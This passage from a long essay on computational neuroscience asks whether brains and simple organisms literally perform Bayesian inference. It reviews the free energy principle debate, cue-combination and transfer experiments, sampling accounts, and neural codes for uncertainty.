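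Kiefer and Hohwy defend the realist by pointing out that contour lines represent something real, namely height, even though nobody expects to find lines on a hillside. If different models give different blankets, the system may simply have many sets of real dependencies, some more interesting than others. This defence is reasonable, but it means that we cannot use a blanket to determine where an organism ends. Kiefer and Hohwy accept this, and say we can tell organisms from their environments well enough without the principle.

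Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson argue in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle* that instrumentalists commit the "literalist fallacy" of concluding that a theory is only a tool because its terms do not match reality literally. No real engine is as efficient as the ideal one Sadi Carnot described, yet we can still learn about real engines from his theory. A Markov blanket could likewise approximately describe a real boundary. They are right that the instrumentalists' conclusion doesn't follow. But this doesn't show that any particular blanket is approximately real, and the thin boundaries around Pearson's chemical spots were poor approximations.

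Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston made a bolder reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). Critics say that claiming an organism *is* a model mistakes the map for the territory. The paper replies that the free energy principle is a scientist's map of systems that themselves act as maps of their surroundings, so the word "model" describes the organism correctly and the critics are mistaken. This view is coherent, and it would fit a brain that really does model its environment. But the principle also counts the pebble's core as a map, so we need some other reason to think that the brain is a map in any stronger sense.

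### Is the principle testable?

No experiment could refute the free energy principle itself, as Friston and his co-authors accept. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe its mathematics as a set of truisms. They think the principle applies to the world through process theories, which propose how particular systems carry it out.

Friston's essay on "as if" shows how loose this connection is. He derives predictive coding, the theory that brain areas pass on the errors in one another's predictions, by adding three approximations to the principle. These treat groups of hidden causes as independent, beliefs as bell curves, and slow quantities as fixed while fast ones settle. If experiments refuted predictive coding, a defender could drop an approximation and keep the principle. For the same reason, evidence for predictive coding gives the principle little support.

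One can still test whether the principle applies to a given system by checking whether the system has the required blanket and synchronisation map. If it lacks them, the principle's scope is narrower, but the principle is not shown to be false. The comparison with the principle of least action is therefore only partly fair. A physicist who has written down a system's energies can use least action to predict motions that nobody has observed, whereas applying the steady-state theorem requires first knowing how the system and its surroundings vary together.

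### Four conditions

If neither a mathematical equivalence nor correct outputs are enough, we can work out what else the literal reading needs by asking what the failed examples lack:

1. The system's states carry its uncertainty as well as its best estimate.
2. The system has something that plays the role of a prior and something that plays the role of a likelihood, and each can change without the other.
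3. When either changes, the posterior changes roughly as Bayes' rule requires.
4. Other processes in the system use the posterior, including its uncertainty.

**Uncertainty.** A system can produce the estimates of a Bayesian filter without representing uncertainty. The variance of the earlier Kalman filter, for example, soon settles at about 0.62, and from then on the filter moves its estimate 62% of the way towards each new reading. A device that always moves 62% of the way gives the same estimates without storing a variance. The two differ only when conditions change. If fog raises the sensor noise variance from 1 to 4, and both receive a signal of the change, the filter will move only 29% of the way towards the next reading, but the device will still move 62%.

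The beliefs in the steady-state theorem have the same limitation, since their width never changes. Koblinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between "opportunistic" representations of uncertainty, which a brain would form only for tasks that need them, and "constitutive" ones, which would be part of how it represents things in general. Either kind could meet the condition, but constitutive representations would support a much broader claim about the brain.

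**Separate priors and likelihoods.** Suppose food can be rare or common, and the receptor can be reliable or prone to false alarms. As before, the cell should make the enzyme if the probability of food is above 0.25.

| Food is near | Receptor fires without food | Belief after a firing | Belief after a silence | Make the enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 30% of the time | 0.40 | 0.07 | after a firing |
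| 50% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 | after a firing |
| 20% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.09 | after a firing |
| 50% | 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | always |

A cell that learned from rewards in the first three situations would learn the same habit in each, and that habit would lead it to respond wrongly in the last situation when its receptor was silent. But a cell that tracked the frequency of food separately from the reliability of its receptor could respond correctly there on its first encounter.

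Some critics complain that Bayesian models explain little because they postulate priors without saying where they come from. Rescorla replies that Darwin's theory explained a great deal even though Darwin did not know how heredity worked. But biologists could look for the mechanism of heredity, and a prior that can change independently gives neuroscientists something similar to look for. The prior can be something other than an explicit number, such as the protein's starting level in the cell that adds logarithms.

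The updating condition rules out the look-up table. If an experimenter raised that protein's starting level from −1.39 to 0, the cell's belief after a firing should rise from 0.40 to 0.73 without any learning. A cell that uses a table couldn't show this change because it has no starting level to raise.

The updating can be approximate, but it is hard to say how approximate. Kirchhoff and colleagues quote Jakob Hohwy's view that a system literally does "approximate inference" if its states are close to those it would have if it computed exact inference, even if it does no computations over probabilities. This seems too generous, because a pebble with a steady enough core would qualify. A minimum standard might be that the system's beliefs do better than a belief that never changes. In the three-variable example, the beliefs from the synchronisation map did not meet even this standard.

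**Use.** The protein that tracked the odds of food but affected nothing else in the cell fails this condition. Kirchhoff gives a neural example in *The Idealized Mind*. Scientists often average a neuron's firing rate over many repetitions of the same stimulus and say that the neuron uses this average to send a message, but only the scientists have access to the average, because no other neuron receives it. The average internal state in the steady-state theorem has the same problem.

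How a system uses its state can also help settle which beliefs it has. The machine that stores heads minus tails had two equally consistent readings, one with possible biases of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose we connect it to a device that can pay 85 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin favours heads, and the device buys only when the difference is 3 or more. This makes sense on the first reading, where the belief that the coin favours heads is 0.84 at a difference of 2 and 0.93 at 3. On the second reading, the belief at 3 is only 0.77, and buying would lose money on average until the difference reached 5.

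An observer could keep the second reading by assuming that the device values a winning ticket at $1.15. In that case, at a difference of 3, the device should also pay up to 26 cents for a ticket that wins if the coin favours tails, whereas on the first reading it should pay no more than 7 cents. If the device values both kinds of win equally, offering it that ticket for 15 cents would distinguish the two readings.

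## Can behaviour show whether a system is Bayesian?

Offering the coin-counting device a second ticket would narrow down what it might believe, even though the experimenter would observe only its purchases. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people for over twenty years, and these provide most of the evidence that perception is Bayesian.

### Sight and touch

In 2002, vision scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had four people judge the height of a computer-simulated raised bar, about 55 mm tall, by looking at it, grasping it between finger and thumb, or both. A stereo display showed the bar, and motorised devices pushed back on the fingers. This let the experimenters add noise to the display and make the bar look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt without the participants noticing.

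If the errors of the two senses are independent and normally distributed, and the prior is flat, the best estimate is a weighted average. Each sense's weight depends on its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance:

weight on sight = (1/σ²sight) / (1/σ²sight + 1/σ²touch).

The experimenters first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the bar's height. By sight, the threshold was 4% with a clear display and 20% with the noisiest one. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so the weight on sight should be 0.085² / (0.085² + 0.04²) = 0.82 with the clear display and 0.15 with the noisiest. A bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall should then seem about 56.9 mm tall with the clear display and 52.9 mm with the noisiest.

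People's judgements came close to these predictions. The match is impressive because the predictions came from separate measurements and had no free parameters. The noise level changed at random between trials, so people must have set the weights within the second that each bar was present.

The combined estimate should also be more precise than either sense alone, and it was. But this result is weaker evidence at the extremes. With the clear display, the predicted threshold is 3.6%, close to the 4% that someone who ignored touch completely would get.

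Other experiments have found only part of this pattern. In *Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination*, Rosas, Wagemans and colleagues (2005) found that people judging the slant of a surface from its texture and by touch gave more weight to the more reliable cue but did not combine the cues optimally. A cruder rule can also be hard to distinguish from the optimal one. If two independent cues have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the best weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.83 and a plain average has one of 0.90. According to *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* (2025), earlier studies that suggested people optimally combine cues to someone's emotions had not tested a rival model. The new study therefore added one that weights all cues equally.

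### A learned prior

The bar experiment assumed a flat prior. *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Körding and Wolpert, 2004) tested whether people can learn a prior. Ten people reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor marked the finger's position, but the computer shifted it sideways by a different amount on each trial. The shifts followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through each reach, the cursor either appeared for a tenth of a second, clearly or with medium or large blur, or did not appear at all.

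Suppose the cursor seems to have shifted by 2 cm. Shifts of 1.8 cm are more common than shifts of 2.2 cm, so the true shift was probably a little less than 2 cm. The best estimate is a weighted average of the shift the person saw and the usual shift of 1 cm, with less weight on what they saw if it was blurry. The table uses the sensory uncertainties that Körding and Wolpert inferred from people's errors.

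| Cursor halfway | Sensory uncertainty | Weight on what the person saw | Best estimate if the shift seems to be 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.36 cm | 0.66 | 1.66 cm |
| medium blur | 0.67 cm | 0.36 | 1.36 cm |
| large blur | 0.80 cm | 0.28 | 1.28 cm |
| not shown | – | 0 | 1.00 cm |

After 1,000 practice trials, people corrected by 0.97 cm on average when they did not see the cursor, so they had learned the usual shift. When they saw the cursor, they relied on it less as the blur increased.

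Körding and Wolpert chose the uncertainties in the table to fit the errors, assuming that people are Bayesian. Measuring the uncertainties independently would be difficult because even a beginner would combine the feedback with some unknown prior. Körding and Wolpert therefore described the match with Bayesian inference as qualitative.

### The same averages from a table

A person could produce all the estimates in that table without a prior or a likelihood, by keeping a list with an entry for each combination of blur and apparent shift. The entry for "medium blur, 2 cm" starts at 2 cm. Each time this combination comes up, the person corrects by the amount in the entry, sees the true shift at the end of the reach, and moves the entry a tenth of the way towards it. The true shifts on these trials average 1.36 cm, so the entry settles close to 1.36 cm. The person then behaves like a Bayesian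 because the average true shift for each combination is the Bayesian estimate.

Körding and Wolpert anticipated the objection that people might be using a learned lookup table. They showed people where the cursor had ended up only on trials with a clear view, so nobody could learn separate entries for blurry trials. If people had applied the entries from clear trials to every trial, they would have given what they saw the same weight whatever the blur. Instead, the weight varied with the blur.

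This is a good control, but it doesn't rule out a general habit of trusting blurry things less. People have learned over their lives that such things are hard to locate, and the habit would shift the weights in the same direction. The control is also missing from the paper's second experiment, where six new people learned a prior with two peaks 4 cm apart. Their corrections followed the curve that a Bayesian with that prior would produce. However, they saw the final position on every trial, to speed up learning, so a list of entries would have produced the same curve.

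Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* that near-optimal performance is necessary for the claim that perception is Bayesian inference but is only weak evidence for it. They show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine cues almost optimally.

### Changing one part at a time

Their alternative is to test for transfer by changing the prior, the likelihood or the losses and seeing whether the system adjusts at once. A Bayesian system should, like the cell that tracked the frequency of food separately from the reliability of its receptor, but a system with only learned responses should not.

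For example, suppose someone in the reaching experiment has practised with both clear and medium-blur feedback. The standard deviation of the shifts then rises from 0.5 cm to 1 cm, and for a while the person sees only clear feedback. When the medium blur returns, a Bayesian will give it a weight of 0.69, up from 0.36. Someone using a list will still give it 0.36, because the entries for medium blur have not changed.

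*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment like this, which Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Kording ran in 2014. People estimated positions from a reliable cue and an unreliable one for 400 trials, with feedback. The prior then switched from narrow to wide or the other way round, and for 200 trials people saw only one of the cues. When the other cue returned, now without feedback, people immediately weighted it differently than they had before.

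The cue looked the same as it had before the switch, so a habit of trusting blurry things less cannot explain the change. But a person could have adjusted a single "trust what I see" setting during the 200 trials and then applied it to everything. To rule this out, the change has to match the Bayesian prediction in size as well as direction.

Other experiments have tested different parts of the theory:

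- **The prior.** People tend to assume that light comes from above when they judge shapes from shading. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst showed in 2004 that this assumption shifts if people also feel the shapes and the touch information implies a different light direction. The shift carried over to a different task, which a list of responses for the trained task would not predict.
- **The likelihood.** Ulrik Beierholm, Steven Quartz and Ladan Shams (2009) asked people to locate flashes and sounds, and changed the visual contrast drastically. The priors they estimated from people's answers stayed the same.
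- **The loss.** Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy (2003) had people touch a target quickly while avoiding an overlapping penalty zone. When the penalty changed, people moved their aim by close to the best amount, with no sign of gradual learning.

### When transfer is only partial

Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder. Twenty-six people looked for a hidden octopus whose position came from one of two priors, narrow for white octopuses and wide for black ones (or the reverse). Their cue was eight dots scattered around the true position. The dots had a small or medium spread for three blocks of 300 trials, and dots with a large spread appeared only after that.

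With the wide prior, an ideal observer would give the medium dots a weight of 0.85 and the widely spread ones 0.58. People gave both similar weights, with no statistically significant difference. More exposure did not change this, so they did not seem to be learning a new list of responses. In a second experiment, twelve other people got a hint that one octopus tended to stay in one area while the other moved around a lot. They gave the widely spread dots less weight than the medium ones, but still far too much.

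The failure is hard to interpret because people may not have known how unreliable the new dots were. If so, they could have been combining a prior and a likelihood correctly but with the wrong numbers. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, designed a measure to separate errors in the numbers from errors in combining them. They used each person's behaviour in training to estimate that person's prior and likelihood, and predicted from these how the weight should change in the new condition. The transfer score is the actual change divided by the predicted one. If the weight should fall from 0.9 to 0.7 but falls only to 0.8, the score is 0.5.

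In the first experiment, people had to combine a familiar prior with a familiar cue that they had never seen together. The average score was about 0.5, whether people had learned the two priors one after the other or mixed together. It was again about 0.5 in a second sample of 159 people. The second experiment introduced a new level of spread in the cue:

| New spread | Median score, first sample | Median score, second sample |
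|---|---|---|
| Between the spreads used in training | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Wider than any used in training | 0.35 | 0.40 |

An observer with a correct model of how the dots were generated should have done equally well in both cases. But neither a straight-line rule fitted to the training trials nor a model that stored past examples explained the data, and the Bayesian model fitted better than both. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn a shortcut that maps cues to approximate posteriors, and that it works well near their past experience and less well outside it.

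The scores are noisy. In the second experiment, most people gave the cue a weight close to 1, where a tiny difference in weight implies a very different prior. The scores for spreads within the training range were statistically indistinguishable from 1, but they varied so much between people that we can't conclude much from this.

If Lin and colleagues are right, whether people pass a transfer test depends on how far the new condition is from what they know. A shortcut trained on enough combinations of priors and cues would pass any test within their range. Passing therefore rules out a stored list of separate responses, but it does not show that the system computes each posterior from a prior and a likelihood.

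### Changing everything except the best response

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, reversed the test. They changed the prior and the costs together, in such a way that the best responses stayed the same. ("Metamers" is a term from colour vision, for physically different lights that look identical.)

In the bacterium example, food was near one time in five and brought in 4 units of energy, and the cell did best to make the enzyme only after the receptor fired. Suppose food is now near half the time but brings in only 1.75 units. The best rule is the same, so the wire from receptor to gene would still follow it.

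A cell with a separate prior and payoff has to learn both new values, and it may learn one before the other. If it learns that food is worth less before it learns that food is more common, it will still assign a probability of 0.4 to food being near after a firing. By its estimate, making the enzyme will return only 0.7 units for the 1 it uses, so the cell will stop making it until it learns the new prior. A temporary fall in performance is therefore evidence for separate internal quantities.

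Sohn and Jazayeri applied this test to two tasks that researchers had explained in Bayesian terms. The results supported Bayesian learning when people reproduced time intervals but not when they corrected for a rotated cursor, a task similar to the reaching experiment with the shifted cursor. So people may use separate priors and costs in one task and a learned response in another, and evidence from one task is a poor guide to how they do another.

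### Recovering the prior from behaviour

Even if we grant that a person is Bayesian, their behaviour may not show which prior they have, because a difference in the losses can offset a difference in the prior. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, note that a difference in the likelihood can offset either. Researchers get round this by making assumptions about the shapes of all three, such as that sensory noise is normally distributed.

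Even then, there can be a problem with noise in the muscles. Suppose someone estimates a length and gives what they see a weight of 0.8. This means the sensory variance is a quarter of the prior variance, but doesn't tell us the size of either. The variability of their responses to the same length should help, because it equals

weight² × sensory variance + motor variance.

Say that it is 0.25. Two quite different people would produce this number:

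| | Prior variance | Sensory variance | Motor variance | Response variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Person B | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

No number of extra trials in this condition would distinguish them. One solution is to measure the motor variance separately, for example by having people aim at something they can see clearly. The other is to blur the stimulus until the weight falls to 0.5, where the sensory variance equals the prior variance. Person A's response variance should then be 0.34 and person B's 0.295.

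Acerbi and colleagues found both effects in simulations with a far more flexible model. In a task where people reproduce time intervals, the recovered priors were usually too narrow because the model did not separate sensory noise from motor noise well. Doubling the number of trials in one condition helped only slightly, and rewarding people in a way that encouraged them to report the single most probable interval made the estimates much worse. The design that measured motor noise separately was the most accurate of the four in 79% of comparisons, against 6% for the standard design. But in a task where people judged speed at two levels of contrast, and so two levels of noise, the simulations recovered the prior for slow speeds fairly well. This is reassuring about Rescorla's example, a model that explains motion illusions by such a prior.

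The direction of a bias can also mislead an experimenter about the prior. Michael Hahn and Xue-Xin Wei showed in 2024 that, in a Bayesian observer, biases are the sum of an attraction towards the prior, a repulsion from values that the senses encode most precisely, and an effect of the ends of the range. If the senses encode common values most precisely, the first two act in opposite directions. A person can therefore have a strong prior for vertical lines and still see a nearly vertical line as more tilted than it is. An experimenter who assumed that biases always point towards the prior would infer the opposite of what the person believes.

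Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, used data at several levels of perceptual uncertainty to separate people's priors from their costs. They found that the priors mostly matched the true statistics, but the costs were more complicated than the squared error that models usually assume, because effort also mattered.

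### Just-so stories

Critics argue that this flexibility makes Bayesian explanations too easy to construct. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected to "Bayesian Fundamentalism", their term for explaining behaviour as rational without regard to mechanism or to evidence about the environment. The following year, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared many Bayesian models to just-so stories. They argued that modellers adjust priors, likelihoods and losses after seeing the data, and rarely check whether a simple non-Bayesian rule would have predicted the same thing.

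In the size–weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier when lifted. Large things are usually heavier than small ones, so a prior based on this fact should make the larger object feel heavier. For a while, the illusion was a standard example of "anti-Bayesian" perception. Then in 2016, Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams explained it with a Bayesian model that uses a prior over the objects' relative densities. Their model may well be right, but if it takes a new prior to accommodate an apparent refutation, the fit alone is not much evidence that perception is Bayesian.

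Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in 2012 that their critics, Bowers and Davis, had misunderstood what Bayesian models are for and had not compared the approach with a specific alternative. They argued that Bayesian modelling is a framework for working out what follows from given assumptions, and that using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that people are optimal. Individual models make predictions that can fail.

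This is a reasonable defence, but it means that, as with the free energy principle, the success of one model does little to support the framework. A success counts for more when the researchers fixed more of the model before they looked at the behaviour. The experiment with the bar does very well by this standard, because the experimenters measured both variances beforehand. The reaching experiment is in between, since the experimenters imposed the prior but fitted the sensory noise. Requiring people's priors to match the real frequencies in their environment would be stricter still, but it risks rejecting a real Bayesian whose beliefs about the world are wrong.

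Comparing models can help show that a system is Bayesian only if the comparison includes non-Bayesian models. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* (2025) compared two models of how people locate a speaker from sight and sound. In one, people always fuse the two signals. In the other, called Bayesian causal inference, they first consider whether the signals have the same source. The causal inference model explained 94% of the variance and fit much better than the fusion model. But the fusion model is also Bayesian, so the comparison shows which kind of Bayesian model fits better, not whether a non-Bayesian model would fit as well.

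### Errors

People often depart from the Bayesian answer even in simple tasks. In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many such findings in perception and concluded that researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build models that explain both good and bad performance.

Some departures from Bayesian inference are a matter of degree. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a test in which people are told all the relevant probabilities, so they have nothing to learn. It measures how strongly they respond to the prior and to the evidence, where 1 is the Bayesian amount for each. Both numbers tend to be below 1, and the number for the evidence tends to be lower. If the bacterium responded to a firing at half the Bayesian strength, its belief would rise from 0.2 to 0.29 instead of 0.4.

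Other errors go in the opposite direction from what Bayesian inference predicts. In one study, humans and monkeys judged whether, or how far, an image had moved during a saccade, a rapid jump of the eyes. When they judged how far it had moved, they relied more on their expectations as uncertainty increased, as a Bayesian would. When they only had to say whether it had moved, they relied less on their expectations as the image became noisier, but not as uncertainty from their own eye movements increased. A model that learned to sort sensory signals directly into "moved" and "did not move" explained the reversal.

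Confidence may be another exception. An ideal observer's confidence is its probability of being right, which depends on both the prior and how noisy the senses are. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* tested whether human confidence uses both, and found that it seems to ignore the prior. If this holds up, it is a problem for the literal reading, which requires that other processes in the system can use the posterior.

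### Sampling

Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2016 that brains are Bayesian but do not calculate with probabilities. On their account, a brain draws a few samples from the posterior, meaning that it generates possible answers with the right relative frequencies, and acts on those. It would be an exact Bayesian with infinitely many samples, but it makes systematic mistakes because it draws only a few.

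If a person estimates a position by averaging *k* samples, their mean squared error is 1 + 1/*k* times the smallest possible, so one sample doubles the error but ten increase it by only 10%. Sampling might therefore suit a brain that has to act quickly.

Sampling can also explain why people respond too weakly to evidence. In a later version of the theory, a person who has drawn ten samples allows for the small number by estimating a probability as (number of successes + 1) / 12. The average estimate is then closer to 0.5 than the true probability is, much as people's judgements are. A true probability of 0.9 gives an average estimate of 0.83, and a true probability of 0.1 gives 0.17.

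The octopus experiment contains a possible sign of sampling. On some trials people saw no dots and had to guess from the prior alone. The best guess is the centre of the prior, so an ideal observer would click in the same place every time. Instead, people's clicks varied with a typical standard deviation of 1.4% of the screen's width for the narrow prior and 2.5% for the wide one, and the true positions had standard deviations of 1.3% and 2.5%. We would expect this if each click were a single sample from the prior, but also if people clicked where they remembered finding an earlier octopus.

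*On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) provides evidence against sampling. The experimenters drew the prior on the screen in every trial, so people did not have to remember it. People still performed below the optimum, but by about as much for simple priors as for complicated ones, which suggests that complicated priors are usually difficult because they are hard to learn. The experimenters also compared many models of the errors. Models in which people act on one sample or the average of several did worse than one in which people misjudge the prior's parameters and then choose with some random variation.

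## What do measurements inside brains, cells and artificial networks show?

People who misjudge a prior and people who act on a few samples from a posterior can make similar errors, so it helps to look at what produces them. Researchers have done this in brains, bacteria, neurons grown in a dish and artificial networks. For each, we can ask which of the four conditions for literal inference the evidence supports: states that carry uncertainty, a prior and a likelihood that can change separately, updating that roughly follows Bayes' rule, and other processes that use the result.

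### Uncertainty in the visual cortex

In 2020, Edgar Walker, James Cotton, Wei Ji Ma and Andreas Tolias published an experiment with two monkeys that had learned to sort striped patterns, called gratings, by their tilt. The tilts came from two categories with the same average, one narrow and one wide. A monkey should choose the narrow category for tilts near the average and the wide one for tilts far from it, but the best boundary depends on how well it can see the grating.

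Suppose the tilts have a standard deviation of 3 degrees in the narrow category and 15 degrees in the wide one. If the monkey's measurement has a typical error of 2 degrees, the best boundary is 6.3 degrees from the average. If the grating is faint and the error rises to 10 degrees, the best boundary moves out to 13.4 degrees. A measured tilt of 10 degrees from the average should therefore count as wide if the grating is clear and narrow if it is faint.

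The experimenters recorded from the monkeys' primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They trained an artificial network to convert the activity on each trial into a likelihood function, which gives the probability of that activity for every possible tilt. A broader function means more uncertainty about the tilt. The full function predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate of the tilt did, even among trials with the same true tilt.

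That last comparison matters because contrast affects both neurons and choices. If the prediction worked only because faint gratings look different from clear ones, the activity might reflect contrast rather than uncertainty. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, a review by several research groups, see the method's ability to relate neural uncertainty to behaviour while the image stays the same as a strength. But they warn that attention could still confound the result, because when a monkey's attention lapses, its visual neurons may respond less and its choices may become more erratic without one causing the other. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for the first condition but only correlational evidence for the last.

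The review describes similar results from fMRI experiments in people, which measure blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. Uncertainty decoded from the early visual cortex correlated with how variable people's reports were and with how uncertain they said they felt. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (Chetverikov and Jehee, 2023) examined the shape of the distribution as well as its width. They reasoned that a moving object leaves a streak, which reveals the line of motion but not which of the two opposite directions the object moved in. The distributions they decoded from visual cortex had two peaks, which a mean and a width could not have captured, and the peaks predicted the direction and size of people's errors.

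### Three codes for a probability

*How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024) compares three of the several ways neurons could encode a probability distribution, on behalf of proponents of rival theories.

In a *probabilistic population code*, the spikes of many neurons act as evidence. Suppose one neuron fires 8 spikes on average for a vertical line and 4 for a horizontal one, and a second neuron does the reverse. If the counts vary randomly according to a Poisson distribution, as neuroscientists usually assume, each extra spike from the first neuron doubles the odds on "vertical" and each extra spike from the second halves them. The evidence therefore depends only on the difference between the two counts, as in the machine that stores heads minus tails. With 7 spikes from the first neuron, 5 from the second and equal priors, the odds are 4 to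 1, a probability of 0.8.

The code also handles changes in brightness. If a brighter line doubles all the average counts, each extra spike still doubles the odds, but the typical difference between the neurons' counts rises from 4 to 8, and the typical belief from 0.94 to 0.996. The code can also combine two senses by adding their spike counts, which multiplies their odds.

In a *neural sampling code*, the activity at any moment is one sample from the posterior. A probability of 0.8 for "vertical" would mean that the population is in its "vertical" pattern 80% of the time. The main prediction of *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) is that uncertainty appears as variability. The variability of visual neurons should therefore fall when a stimulus appears and fall further if its contrast is high, and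 it does. The disadvantage of a sampling code is that reading it takes time. After ten independent samples, an estimate of 0.8 would still have a standard error of about 0.13.

In a *distributed distributional code*, each neuron's firing rate is the average of some function, weighted by the belief. If a neuron's function is 10 for "vertical" and 2 for "horizontal", a belief of 0.8 in "vertical" gives a rate of 8.4. This code makes it easy to average over an irrelevant variable, such as lighting. Suppose the belief in "vertical" should be 0.8 in one kind of lighting and 0.4 in another, and both kinds are equally likely. The rates are 8.4 and 5.2, and their average, 6.8, is the right rate for a belief of 0.6.

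| Code | What carries the belief | What is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic population code | Spike counts, read as evidence | Combining independent evidence, by adding |
| Neural sampling code | How activity varies over time | Ignoring irrelevant variables |
| Distributed distributional code | Average rates, read as expectations | Averaging over irrelevant variables |

Sampling codes and probabilistic population codes are not always mutually exclusive. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) describes work from 2018 which showed that a population that samples under a simple generative model can also be a probabilistic population code for the tilt of a grating. The two descriptions concern different variables. As Walker and colleagues point out, neurons in the primary visual cortex might sample the intensities of small image elements while the experimenter decodes a belief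 about tilt. The decoded uncertainty would then be about something the neurons do not represent. Comparing only how well the codes fit can therefore give a confusing answer unless the experimenter also establishes which variable the probabilities describe.

### Where does the prior enter?

Researchers also disagree about whether early sensory neurons encode the likelihood, with later areas adding the prior, or already encode the posterior. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, show that the usual experiments cannot answer this because they keep the prior fixed. Each likelihood then corresponds to exactly one posterior, so anyone who can decode one can decode the other. They confirmed this with recordings from 169 sessions in which animals saw gratings under a single uniform prior. Decoders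 built for likelihoods and for posteriors did about equally well, with a difference of 0.0024 ± 0.064.

Presenting the same stimuli in two contexts with different priors can show whether a cell encodes the likelihood or the posterior. Suppose the bacterium lives in one place where food is near 20% of the time and in another, equally often, where it is near 50% of the time. After a firing, the correct posteriors are 0.40 and 0.73. If the cell's state encodes only the likelihood, it is the same in both places, and a posterior decoder can do no better than report 0.59 each time. The resulting loss of accuracy shows that the state does not encode the posterior.

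A posterior code is harder to detect this way. A likelihood decoder fails on a posterior code only if different signals in the two contexts lead to the same posterior, because the same state would then stand for two likelihoods. The four posteriors in this example (0.40 and 0.07 in one place, 0.73 and 0.22 in the other) all differ, so a likelihood decoder loses nothing. Kuo and Walker found in simulations that the expected difference between decoders can be ten times smaller for a posterior code than for a likelihood code. For faint gratings, they recommend two bell-shaped priors about 30 degrees apart, each with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. They have so far tested the design only on simulated neurons.

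An experiment on mice did change the prior. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed recordings from 242 brain regions in 139 mice. A grating appeared on the left or right, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. The probability that it would appear on the right switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 20 to 100 trials, without warning. On some trials the contrast was zero, so the mouse had to guess from recent trials.

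The mice guessed correctly on 58.7% of the zero-contrast trials. An ideal observer that worked out the probability of each side from previous trials, and then chose each side as often as that probability suggested, would have scored 61.1%. This is a low benchmark, because matching choices to probabilities is not the best strategy. If the observer knew that the probability was 0.8, it would be right 68% of the time by matching and 80% of the time by always choosing the likelier side. The mice were also slower than the ideal observer to adjust after a switch. But the prior affected their choices most when the contrast was zero and hardly at all when the grating was clear, as Bayes' rule requires, whereas a simple habit of turning the wheel one way would have had the same influence at every contrast.

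Findling and colleagues then tried to decode the ideal observer's prior from activity in about the last half second before the grating appeared. They succeeded in 73 of the 242 regions, when about 12 would be expected by chance. These included early visual areas, motor areas and the frontal cortex. A stricter analysis, which added a second kind of recording, left 58 regions. Posture and movement on video did not explain the result. On zero-contrast trials, the mice chose the right-hand side more often when the decoded prior favoured it.

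This is some of the best evidence that a brain has a prior that changes while the likelihood stays the same, but it is weaker evidence that the prior comes from Bayesian updating. Of the models that Findling and colleagues fitted to the mice's behaviour, the best used a running average of the animal's own recent choices, weighted toward the latest. Such an average is correlated with the ideal prior, so a decoder trained on one will partly pick up the other.

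Other recordings suggest that the brain can encode a prior without using it in Bayesian inference. Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2026), in *Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference*, recorded from the frontal eye field, an area that helps to control eye movements, during the two image-movement tasks described earlier. The area encoded priors for judging whether the image had moved, which was not Bayesian, but not for judging how far it had moved, which was. The evidence is also incomplete on how the brain combines vision with the sense of balance. The review *Decoding self-motion* lists neural signals for each sense's estimate, for its reliability and for conflict between the senses, but finds it uncertain whether the brain combines them into a probability that the signals from both senses have the same cause, which is the central quantity in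 the Bayesian model.

### Why decoding a belief does not show that the brain uses it

The light reaching the retina contains everything needed to calculate a posterior for the objects in view. Haefner and colleagues point out that anyone who records from the retina can apply Bayes' rule to the recording, so a successful decoder is not enough to show that the retina represents a probability. They also require that the brain use the representation and that its later computations follow the rules of probability under the proposed mapping from activity to beliefs. The second requirement is close to the consistency equation, applied to neurons.

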